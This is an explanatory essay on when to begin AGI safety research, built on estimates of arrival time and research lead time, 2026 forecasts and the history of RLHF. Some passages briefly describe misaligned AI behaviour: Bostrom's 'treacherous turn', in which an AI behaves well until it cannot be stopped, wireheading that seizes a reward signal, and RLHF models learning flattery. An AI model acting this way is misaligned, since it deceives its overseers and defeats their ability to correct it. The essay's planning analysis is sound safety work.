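# When to start safety research on a technology whose arrival date is unknown

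## The decision and the quantities it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Some researchers think it could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Safety research aims to prevent this. It includes technical work, such as learning how to build a system whose goals stay compatible with human ones, and work on rules and institutions. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how long the safety research will take, but a funder, a research director or a government office has to decide when to begin.

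People deciding when to begin safety research can start now. They can also pick a later date, say 2035, and not revisit the decision until then. Or they can name an observable event (a trigger) in advance and commit to starting when it happens. People often say "later" without giving a date or an event, which only postpones the decision.

### Arrival time and lead time

When to start depends on two unknown quantities. The arrival time, T, is the number of years from today until the dangerous technology exists. The lead time, D, is the number of years from the start of the safety work until somebody can use its results. The definition includes use because a finished proof or a draft treaty protects nobody until developers build the method into their systems or governments bring the treaty into force. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're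 Wrong*, likewise argues that the right time to worry depends on when the problem will occur and on how long people will take "to prepare and implement a solution".

Work that begins in year s is ready in year s + D. It is in time only if s + D ≤ T, which is the same as saying that the latest useful start is year T − D. If AGI arrives in year 30 and the work takes twenty years, the last useful moment to begin is year 10:

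```
Year              0         10        20        30        40
Start in year 0   ####################          |
Start in year 10            ####################|
Start in year 15                 ###############|####
AGI arrives                                     ^
```

A trigger has to meet the same condition. It helps only if the event comes at least D years before AGI does.

The most common reason for waiting, that AGI is probably far off, concerns only the likely values of T. Russell quotes the best-known version, a remark by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng that the worry resembles one about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Suppose (the figures are invented) that a funder puts 80% on AGI arriving in forty years and 20% on it arriving in twelve. She thinks the safety work is equally likely to take eight years or thirty, regardless of when AGI arrives. She compares starting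 the work today with starting it in year 15.

| T (years) | D (years) | Probability | Latest useful start | Start now | Start in year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 40% | year 32 | in time | in time |
| 40 | 30 | 40% | year 10 | in time | late |
| 12 | 8 | 10% | year 4 | in time | late |
| 12 | 30 | 10% | 18 years ago | late | late |

She has a 90% chance of being ready if she starts now and a 40% chance if she starts in year 15. Waiting lowers her chance by 50 percentage points, even though AGI is "probably far off" on her own figures. Only 10 of those points come from the case in which AGI arrives early. The other 40 come from the case in which AGI is 40 years away and the work turns out to be slow.

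The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris (2016) overstates this point in his talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*. He calls any appeal to the time horizon "a total non sequitur", since we have no idea how long it will take to create the conditions for building AI safely. He is right that we don't know D, but the inequality also depends on T. A funder who could be sure that AGI was two hundred years away would have good reason to spend her money elsewhere for a while.

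Someone can also expect AGI late and still want to start early. In his review *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson quotes Russell's own timeline for superintelligent AI (AI well beyond human ability, so a later milestone than AGI) of about eighty years, which is longer than the typical AI researcher's. In the same passage, Russell calls the arrival inherently unpredictable and says it could come quite suddenly if only one conceptual breakthrough were missing.

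The inequality treats safety work as either ready or useless, although half-finished work can be worth a good deal to people who have to complete it in a hurry. It also leaves out the money and talent that research takes. Waiting does not normally bring the finishing date closer, because someone who starts now can pause and resume in year 15 with everything AI researchers have learned by then. She should therefore finish no later than someone who first looks at the problem in year 15, unless early work commits everyone to a wrong approach. The main argument for waiting is that it can save years of salaries and talent that would otherwise go to research that turns out not to fit the systems people eventually build.

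### Russell's aliens

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a comparison that recurs throughout this debate. If humanity learned that aliens would land in thirty years, he argues, nobody would call that too far off to think about. The warning time varies between versions, and Harris, crediting Russell, makes it fifty years. In Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), as TIME recounts it, the aliens send an email that reads, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." The automatic reply says that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

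The comparison is useful for separating how far away an event is from how urgently people need to prepare for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used it in 2017 to develop a practical test. If somebody suggested doing nothing today about the aliens, a sensible listener would ask what people should do before the landing and how many years ahead each task should begin. A person with no such schedule is procrastinating. It is fair to ask the same of anybody who wants to defer AGI safety work, though a person who has a schedule may be right to wait.

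Russell also gives the example of an asteroid. If astronomers found one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he writes, we would start a worldwide emergency project rather than wait until 2068 to work on a solution. Nobody could say in advance how much time the solution would need.

Both stories leave out uncertainty about whether and when the arrival will happen. The aliens are certain to come and everyone knows roughly when, so T is a fixed number, or at worst a range with firm ends, and only D is uncertain. AGI might never come, or might come in a form that makes today's preparations irrelevant, and either possibility weakens the case for spending heavily now. But AGI could also come sooner than the aliens, who are at least thirty years away. So the comparison overstates how sure we can be that preparation will help, and it may also overstate how much time there is. How these two errors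 balance depends on how likely early arrival is, which we can't learn from the comparison.

The alien analogy also omits the fact that people are building AGI themselves. In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell describes it as a trap to think of AI systems as things "given to us" which a separate community then has to make safe. He says that would be as hopeless as having to make an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. His preferred answer to Ng makes a similar point by comparing us to people who plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there. If he is right, T is partly a matter of choice, since developers can slow down. Safety researchers can also study early versions of the technology and influence its design long before the dangerous version exists, which would be impossible with the aliens.

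### How the dispute arose

In 2015 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, gave a five-step argument for starting at once. If humanity does not destroy itself, it will eventually create human-level AI. Progress will then continue to AI far above the human level. That AI will eventually be so powerful that our existence depends on its goals being aligned with ours. Useful research on that problem is possible now. Since it is possible, we probably should begin, because waiting for a clear and present need would be unwise. Alexander put more than 95% on each of the first three steps and around 50% on each of the last two.

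His readers mostly agreed with that assessment. Hardly anyone disputed the first three steps, but many saw no point in working on the problem yet. They discussed an analogy to computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to solve hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box, and AI safety work done in 2015 might someday look just as quaint.

Alexander replied that the task for now was philosophical. The aim was to find out what kind of problem it was, not to write code for a machine of 2075, and he thought some of the difficulties would apply to very broad classes of mind. One example was wireheading, in which a system that learns from a reward signal seizes control of the signal and stops doing the task. Another was following orders too literally, as when a machine told to end world hunger does so by killing the hungry. People had already identified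 these problems without an advanced AI to examine, which is decent evidence that some early work is possible. It is weaker evidence that early work produces solutions, and Alexander conceded that the answers so far were at a much lower level than the questions.

He then gave three reasons not to leave the matter to better-informed successors, and each can be restated in terms of T and D.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a possible "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while people can stop it and changes course once they can't. If this is right, experience with weaker systems could mislead researchers, and the knowledge gained by waiting might shorten D, the time the safety research takes, much less than hoped. Another possibility is a hard takeoff, a jump from human-level to far greater ability within days or months. In that case, waiting for the first human-level system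 and then testing it thoroughly would work only if D were no longer than the jump.

The last was an ordinary shortage of time. Alexander cited a survey in which the median expert estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2040, then twenty-five years away. He thought an AI might need to handle decision problems such as Pascal's Wager, which philosophers had argued about for 345 years without finding a fully general solution. He also recalled the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where leading researchers gave themselves two months to teach computers to understand human language.

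The copy of Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, is dated 2025, but the answers it summarises are more than a decade old. Respondents thought AI would probably (over 50%) reach "overall human ability" by 2040–50 and very likely (90%) by 2075. They gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. On those numbers, most of the experts thought a hard takeoff unlikely, and part of Alexander's case rested on one. The Dartmouth story is also less one-sided than he made it. It shows that researchers underestimate hard problems, which is a reason to expect a long D, but the problem they underestimated was building AI, so it is equally a reason to expect a long T.

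Institutions formed while the argument continued. *Timeline of AI safety* lists for 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico, an open letter on AI and the founding of OpenAI. For 2016 it lists the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the launch of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the decision by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, to make AI safety a focus area. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued against waiting for a signal, saying that no sign of AGI would be clear enough for everybody to accept. The sceptics still mainly answered that nobody could yet do anything useful.

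### Starting is a matter of degree

Much of this quarrel was between people who had different amounts of work in mind. Starting means committing a stated amount of labor or money, which can be very small, to safety work that would otherwise not happen yet. Yudkowsky advised anyone who planned to work on the problem "later" to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could, and then to publish it despite its flaws. Larger commitments range from one full-time researcher to a small group, an institute, and eventually a whole field with its own students and conferences. An argument that justifies one level may be far too weak to justify the next.

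Alexander asked for a modest effort, not all of civilisation's resources. He thought that the work was limited, if by anything, by a shortage of able people in philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and AI. He said that a boxer had just earned ten times as much from one fight as anyone had ever spent on AI risk. At that level of spending, even a rather small chance of early arrival could justify some work, and refusing to fund it would probably save little.

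It is harder to tell how much work Russell is asking for. Hanson reads *Human Compatible* as saying that there is still plenty of time and that only a few people need to look into the problem. But Russell's article, based on a chapter of the book, ends by calling for "a substantial amount of work to reshape and rebuild the foundations of AI". The alien story alone is enough to justify having a few people look into the problem, but the article's programme would redirect much of a scientific discipline, so defending it requires actual estimates of T and D.

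The level of effort also changes D. Thirty researchers will usually finish sooner than three, but not ten times sooner, because some stages can't begin until others end. A funder who waits and plans to make up the time with a bigger budget is assuming that few stages have to wait for others.

The field that Alexander wanted now exists, but that settles the starting date only for the problems it already works on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists further challenges that very rapid AI progress could bring, including new destructive weapons, the concentration of power in a few hands, the treatment of AI systems that may have minds, and the governance of space. Each has its own T and D. For instance, rules on the treatment of digital minds are in time only if legislatures pass them before such minds exist in large numbers, regardless of progress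 in technical safety.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask which of these challenges people can defer to an aligned superintelligence, one that shares human goals and could do the work much faster. Deferring a problem in this way means waiting for a trigger, the superintelligence's arrival, and is safe only if the problem can still be solved then.

Established programmes also face this choice when they consider expanding. A foundation that pays for ten safety researchers and is considering a hundred must decide whether to hire the other ninety now, in 2030 or when some specified event occurs. Its reasons for hiring the first ten may not be enough to justify hiring ninety more.

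## Estimating the arrival date and the length of the safety work

A forecast such as "AGI by 2038" usually means that the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by 2038. That is too little information for choosing a start date, because five-year and fifteen-year projects depend on different parts of the forecast. A funder needs F(t), the probability that AGI arrives within t years, for every t that matters to her. She can sketch this curve from the years by which she thinks arrival is 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and from the chance that AGI never arrives, which keeps the curve below 100%. The span from her 10% year to her 90% year is her 80% interval.

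### Forecasts of T

The philosopher Toby Ord gives such a sketch in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. His milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038 (F(12) = 50%), his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years (F(3) = 10%, F(100) = 90%), and he puts about a 1 in 5 chance on the next five years (F(5) ≈ 20%). Half of the probability falls in the first 12 years and another 40% is spread over the following 88, so no single year describes the curve well.

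Ord thinks everyone should have a distribution roughly this wide. Well-informed people disagree about the date, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are reading the evidence worse than she is. People known for one date also tend to have wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is famous for expecting AI very soon. In the distribution Ord reproduces, the most likely year for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

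Ord also divides Kokotajlo's curve by US presidential term, which is convenient for officials. The probabilities are 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. An official who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Other groups expect AGI a good deal later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert's answer was 80%. If this happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

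The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80%, the panel's median probability that it does, gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These numbers only approximate the panel's view, because they are products of two medians. They imply that the panel's probability of AGI passes 50% around 2057.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a much larger number of AI researchers since 2016. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but the group didn't publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the year by which the researchers saw a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. The expected wait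 therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Only a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found the researchers it invited.

### The revisions of 2026

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project update their forecasts every few months. One milestone they forecast is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

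In August the AI Futures Project set out a simple calculation behind such dates. It uses u, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a u of about 20. At that rate, u − 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the Automated Coder's arrival in the spring of 2028.

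The estimated wait changes a lot with the inputs. Kokotajlo treats a speedup of 1.04, the bottom of a range that the evaluation organisation METR found in a study of programmers, as roughly the lowest plausible value. From that starting value, u − 1 must double almost nine times, which takes 44 months. With his own starting value and the 3.6-month doubling time that surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the wait falls to 15 months. One well-informed forecaster considered all these inputs within a single method, and the method itself could be wrong.

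Brendan Halstead, a co-author, used the group's full model to estimate a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. His colleague Eli Lifland had similarly adjusted an earlier model's median for a slightly stronger milestone, moving it from December 2028 to 2030. In August he thought the later date looked more accurate.

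By November the group had moved sharply the other way. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group published the update quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

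The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took METR's estimate seriously but did not go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. The technologist Ramez Naam disputes the trend itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. On his reading, the length of research task that OpenAI's systems finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the well-known forecasts implied.

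Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, and found that superforecasters, experts and the public had mostly underestimated the pace of progress. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. But his comparison consists largely of benchmarks and company revenue, and Naam argues that success on benchmarks carries over poorly to messy work. Forecasters who underestimated benchmark progress could therefore still be expecting AGI too early. It seems reasonable to move some probability towards the next few years, but not to treat 2027 as the date.

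### How to average the forecasts

A funder with no strong view of her own can average other people's. The right way is to average the probabilities for each year:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

Here each F is one forecaster's curve, and the weights w add up to 1. The chance of arrival by about the end of 2030 is 50% on the Kokotajlo curve that Ord reproduces and about 20% on Ord's own. The expert panel gives 20% for 2039, so its chance for 2030 must be lower. With equal weights, the average is between 23% and 30%.

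The medians of the three forecasts (2030, 2038 and 2057) average 2042, but together the forecasts imply about a one in four chance that the technology will arrive within four years. A funder who saw only the average might think she had sixteen years.

An average of several people's forecast distributions is wider than most of the individual distributions, because it includes both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between people. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that each of these made up about half of the total variation across all the questions for the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. A funder who adopts the distribution of one expert she trusts may therefore be leaving out about half of the uncertainty.

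Equal weights are only a starting point. She might give more weight to people with good records and less to people who have mostly taken their numbers from one another. Kokotajlo, for example, lengthened his doubling time partly out of respect for Lifland's judgement, so their forecasts shouldn't count as two independent opinions. The same caution applies to the AI Futures Project's three methods for dating the Automated Coder, which extrapolate coding speedups, company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete. The similar dates they gave in August reassured the group, but the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

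Differing definitions are a more serious difficulty. The forecasts so far concern these events:

| Forecast | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | probably in 2027, if nobody slows development |
| Kokotajlo, as reproduced by Ord | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030, 90% some time after 2050 |
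| Ord, 2026 | AI could take over if misaligned and doubles the rate of progress | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2038, 90% by about 2126 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 80% by 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| Same survey | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |

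The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labor to run. A brilliant AI that was too expensive, or that a company kept for its own use, would not count, although it could easily be dangerous. Some of the gap between the panel's forecast and Kokotajlo's therefore exists because they are forecasting different events, and an average of their dates would not be a forecast of either one.

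At the other extreme, 22.3% of the 103 researchers in an online Cybernews poll said AGI is already here, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). For them T is zero. Including their answer in an average would make the estimated arrival date earlier without providing any information about when AI could cause a catastrophe.

The last two rows of the table come from the same survey, and their dates should be close together, since machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. But the researchers' answers are 56 years apart. AI Impacts does not know why, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of the gap. For the previous round of the survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a gap of 69 years at the 50% point (2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations) but only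 ten years at the 10% point (2027 and 2037). The wording therefore shifts the early part of the distribution by fewer years, and the case for starting soon depends mostly on that part.

A funder can make forecasts of different events roughly comparable by choosing the event that sets the deadline for her safety work and adjusting each forecast to it. Suppose she wants a method to be ready before AI companies hand their research over to AI. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues fits that event fairly directly. The expert panel's event would probably come later, perhaps by several years, so she should move the panel's curve earlier before averaging. She also has to account for the conditions a forecast assumes. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow development substantially, she should give a forecast that assumes no slowdown only 70% of that forecaster's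 weight and use a second, later curve for the other 30%.

### What goes into D

Forecasters have put far more effort into estimating T than D. Training people, doing the research and applying the results can partly overlap, so D is the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another, which project managers call the critical path.

Extra staff can do little to shorten serial work, in which each stage has to wait for the previous one. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made this point about software in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). New programmers have to learn the project from the people already working on it, and each one adds to the number of people who have to coordinate. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord compared deep research to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish each storey before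 starting the next. He was unsure how many years of head start this justifies, because the examples of serial work he knew of in business seemed to last a couple of years at most.

Several stages of safety work can't be sped up by adding people. A researcher often can't design the second experiment until she has understood the first. A test on a new generation of models has to wait until the models exist. Laws take time regardless of how many people want them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were to apply later.

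Training researchers also takes time. A doctorate takes around five years, and short fellowships can bring an experienced engineer into the field within months, but both need supervisors. If a funder doubles the number of trainees without adding supervisors, each trainee gets less attention, and the supervisors may have less time for their own research.

Much of D can come after the main work is done, as in Ord's example of writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, which includes finding a publisher, writing the book, waiting for publication, and waiting another year or more for people to read and respond to it. He forecasts a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive first, so the project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

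### From a 2017 paper to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a safety technique with a documented history from first paper to mass use. A person compares two examples of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour people will prefer. Developers then train the original system to behave in ways that the reward model rates highly. This lets them pursue goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as giving helpful answers.

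Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in June 2017. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human choices, which took less than an hour. They also trained systems to play Atari games without access to the score.

Applying the method to language took several more steps. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used it on GPT-2, an early language model. The method worked for style, but the models they trained to summarise articles mostly learned to copy sentences out of them. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues improved the collection of human judgements, and in 2020 they trained a model whose summaries people preferred to ones written by humans. OpenAI then extended the method from summarising to following instructions in general. In January 2022 it made the resulting InstructGPT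 models the default for its paying developers, and at the end of November it released ChatGPT to the public.

The first paper came four years and seven months before commercial use and five years and five months before mass use, more than twice as long as in Ord's business examples. These figures leave out earlier research. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published a method for training a system from a person's live ratings, and counting from then gives thirteen years.

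More staff in 2017 might have saved some of this time, but probably not most of it. Stiennon's team built on the problems that Ziegler's team had found, and nobody could have tried the method on GPT-3, the model behind InstructGPT, before OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020. So part of D was time spent waiting for AI to improve, and the same may be true of any technique that researchers have to test on systems close to the dangerous ones.

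RLHF was probably an easy case for adoption. The company that did much of the research also sold the product, customers liked the results, and no government had to pass a law. A technique that made AI slower or more expensive might take much longer to be adopted unless regulators required it. RLHF also has not solved the original problem. It trains a system to produce what people approve of, which can include flattery, and people can't judge work that they don't understand. The four years and seven months it took to get this useful but partial method into products is therefore a poor guide to how long a complete solution would take.

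### How many people do the work

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical field grew by about 26% a year and the whole field by about 40%. Some of the increase may come from more thorough counting, and it is often hard to say which research at an AI company counts as safety research.

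Technical AI safety research is still a small field compared with AI research as a whole. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts, for its latest survey, found 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. This count and the count of technical safety researchers measure different things, but they suggest that there are a few technical safety researchers for every hundred people publishing on AI.

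Such fast growth also means that many of the researchers are new to the field. If the field doubled between 2022 and 2025, at least half of its technical researchers in 2025 had less than three years' experience in it. A funder who estimates D by dividing the amount of work by the number of researchers will underestimate D, because many of them are still learning.

### Why doubling the staff may not help much

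Suppose a research director wants a reliable method for detecting hidden goals in AI systems, and wants every leading company to use it. Each stage of the work can start only when the previous one is finished. The figures in this example are invented.

| Stage | Years with 20 people | Years with 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit and train the team | 1 | 1.5 |
| Find a method that works on small models | 3 | 3 |
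| Test it on many models and tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Repeat the tests on the next generation of models | 2 | 2 |
| Build it into the companies' systems | 1 | 1 |
| Pass a rule that makes every company use it | 2 | 2 |
| D | 11 | 10.5 |

Doubling the team saves six months. Only the broad testing divides easily among more people. If S is the number of years of serial work, P the number of years that the original team needs for work it could share out, and n the factor by which the team grows, then

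D = S + P/n

Here S is 9 and P is 2, so doubling the team should reduce D from 11 years to 10. Half of that gain disappears because the same few supervisors have to train twice as many people. Even an unlimited number of researchers would need at least nine years.

Overlapping the stages shortens D more. If officials draft and pass the rule while the team repeats its tests, D falls to nine years with the original twenty people. But if the tests then show that the method doesn't work, the officials have to start again.

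Extra people can still be worth having, because research often fails. Suppose the method in the second stage has a 50% chance of failing and a failure adds three years, so the expected delay is 1.5 years. If the twenty additional people try a different method at the same time, and the two failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 25% and the expected delay falls to nine months. A larger team may therefore make long delays less likely, even if it does little to improve the best case. A budget request based on halving D by doubling the staff is still almost certainly wrong.

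AI could shorten D as well, by writing code, running experiments and perhaps proposing ideas. That would speed up some of the serial thinking, but it would help much less with passing a law or waiting for a new model. Even people who expect very fast AI progress allow for such delays in AI development. In his August forecast for the AI Futures Project, Halstead gave a 25% chance that unknown serial bottlenecks would make the step from an Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts take at least six months.

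### Putting the two estimates together

For work that starts today, the chance of finishing in time is the sum, over every possible length d, of the chance that the work takes d years multiplied by the chance that AGI takes longer than that:

P(in time) = Σ P(D = d) × [1 − F(d)]

Ord's forecast gives an 80% chance that transformative AI is more than five years away and a 50% chance that it is more than twelve years away.

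A programme that aims to finish in 2038, because that is Ord's median, has an even chance of being late, by his forecast. Planning for a single early date is no better, since a programme that spends everything by the end of 2027 has nothing left if AGI comes in 2035. Mowshowitz criticises plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and also plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later.

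Another mistake is to treat D, the length of the safety work, as known. Suppose the research director expects the work to take five years but, on reflection, thinks it is equally likely to take twelve. Fixing D at five years gives an 80% chance of finishing in time. If the work takes twelve years, the chance is 50%, so the overall chance is 65%.

Counting only research time causes an even larger error. If the researchers need five years, and companies and regulators take another seven to put the result into practice, then D is twelve years and the chance falls to 50%. The researchers might publish on schedule in 2031, but the technology could still arrive before the result is in use.

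The formula assumes that T and D are independent, but they probably aren't. If AI progress is fast, researchers get advanced models to test sooner and more help from AI, so their part of D may shrink, but legislatures are unlikely to speed up as much. A careful planner would therefore estimate D twice, once assuming AGI arrives within about five years and once assuming it takes decades.

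## How probable early arrival must be to justify starting

A safety programme takes D years whenever it begins. A funder who delays it by w years therefore loses something only if AGI arrives between year D and year D + w. If AGI arrives earlier, even a programme that starts today will be late, and if it arrives later, the delayed programme will also be ready.

Toby Ord's forecast, in his essay for Forethought, gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance of arriving within twelve. Suppose the work takes five years and the funder is thinking of waiting seven:

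| Arrival | Probability | Start now | Start in year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 5 | 20% | late | late |
| Between years 5 and 12 | 30% | in time | late |
| After year 12, or never | 50% | in time | in time |

The delay therefore has a 30% chance of mattering. In the notation used for forecasts, this probability is F(D + w) − F(D), which here is F(12) − F(5).

Finishing in time helps only if AGI would otherwise cause a catastrophe and the work prevents it. Let q be the chance that both are true. If AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the finished work would prevent one such catastrophe in ten, then q is 1%. This is an assumption, since nobody has measured q. If it is right, waiting seven years lowers humanity's chance of survival by 30% × 1%, or 0.3 percentage points.

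The funder also needs V, the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, and C, the cost of not waiting. She should start now if

[F(D + w) − F(D)] × q × V > C

Dividing both sides by qV gives the start threshold, C/(qV). Starting now is justified if the probability of arrival in the relevant years exceeds this threshold.

C is what a funder gains by waiting. It is usually less than the programme's whole budget, because she will probably spend the money later. Suppose the programme costs $1 billion. If her money earns 5% a year above inflation, she needs only about $710 million today to pay for the same programme in year 7, so waiting saves $290 million. If she also expects to waste about $500 million on early research that won't fit the systems eventually built, C is roughly $800 million. For V, she counts only the 8 billion or so people alive today and values each life at $5,000, about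 what the best malaria charities spend to save one. V is then $40 trillion, qV is $400 billion and the threshold is 0.2%. The 30% from Ord's forecast is 150 times as high.

Someone who expects AGI very soon may have less reason to begin a long project than someone who expects it later. Ord divides Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, which gives a 35% chance that AGI arrives between January 2029 and January 2033 and a 13% chance that it arrives in the four years after that. If a two-year project slips by four years and ends in January 2033 instead of January 2029, the delay has a 35% chance of mattering. If a six-year project slips from 2033 to 2037, the chance is only 13%, because by Kokotajlo's forecast AGI will probably arrive before the project could finish even without the delay.

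### When unfinished work is worth something

So far a programme that finishes a month late has counted as worthless. If each year of the five-year programme instead delivers a fifth of its benefit, work that starts now is of some use even if AGI arrives in year 3, which strengthens the case for starting now. But work that starts in year 7 is also of some use if AGI arrives in year 10, which weakens that case.

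These two corrections almost cancel. Ord also gives a 10% chance of arrival by year 3. If the probability is spread evenly between his figures for years 3, 5 and 12, partial credit adds about 11 percentage points for arrivals in the first five years and removes about 11 for arrivals between years 7 and 12, leaving the relevant probability at 30%. It stays between 29% and 31% even if most of the benefit comes in the first year or in the last.

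An error in D, the time the work takes, matters much more. If the work takes twelve years, a seven-year delay makes a difference only if AGI arrives between years 12 and 19. On a smooth curve through Ord's points, the chance of that is only about 9%, because half of his probability comes earlier and much of the rest is spread over the following century. A funder who thinks five years and twelve are equally likely should average the two results, which gives about 20%. For someone who thinks AGI is most likely to arrive in the 2040s, the longer project would be more urgent to start.

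### A separate threshold for each size of effort

Both q and C depend on how much work the funder is considering. The second five hundred researchers will probably add less to q than the first five hundred did, so if C grows in proportion to the number of researchers, the threshold is probably higher for a larger programme.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how much less for problems whose difficulty is almost completely unknown. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), he supposes that a problem yields once people have spent a certain amount of effort on it, and not before. Nobody knows the amount even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test of such ignorance, he suggests that no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, should have more than about a 30% chance of containing the answer. He then approximates by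 giving every doubling of effort the same chance of success. If the problem needs at least a researcher-years and at most b, the chance of solving it with r is

P(success) = ln(r/a) / ln(b/a)

One more researcher-year adds about 1/(r × ln(b/a)), so its value falls in proportion to the work already planned.

Suppose a safety problem could need anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of solving it. Suppose also that starting the hundredth researcher-year now is worthwhile if the relevant arrival probability is at least 0.5%. The threshold then rises as the programme grows:

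| Researcher-years | Chance of success | Added by one more researcher-year | Start threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.011% | 5% |
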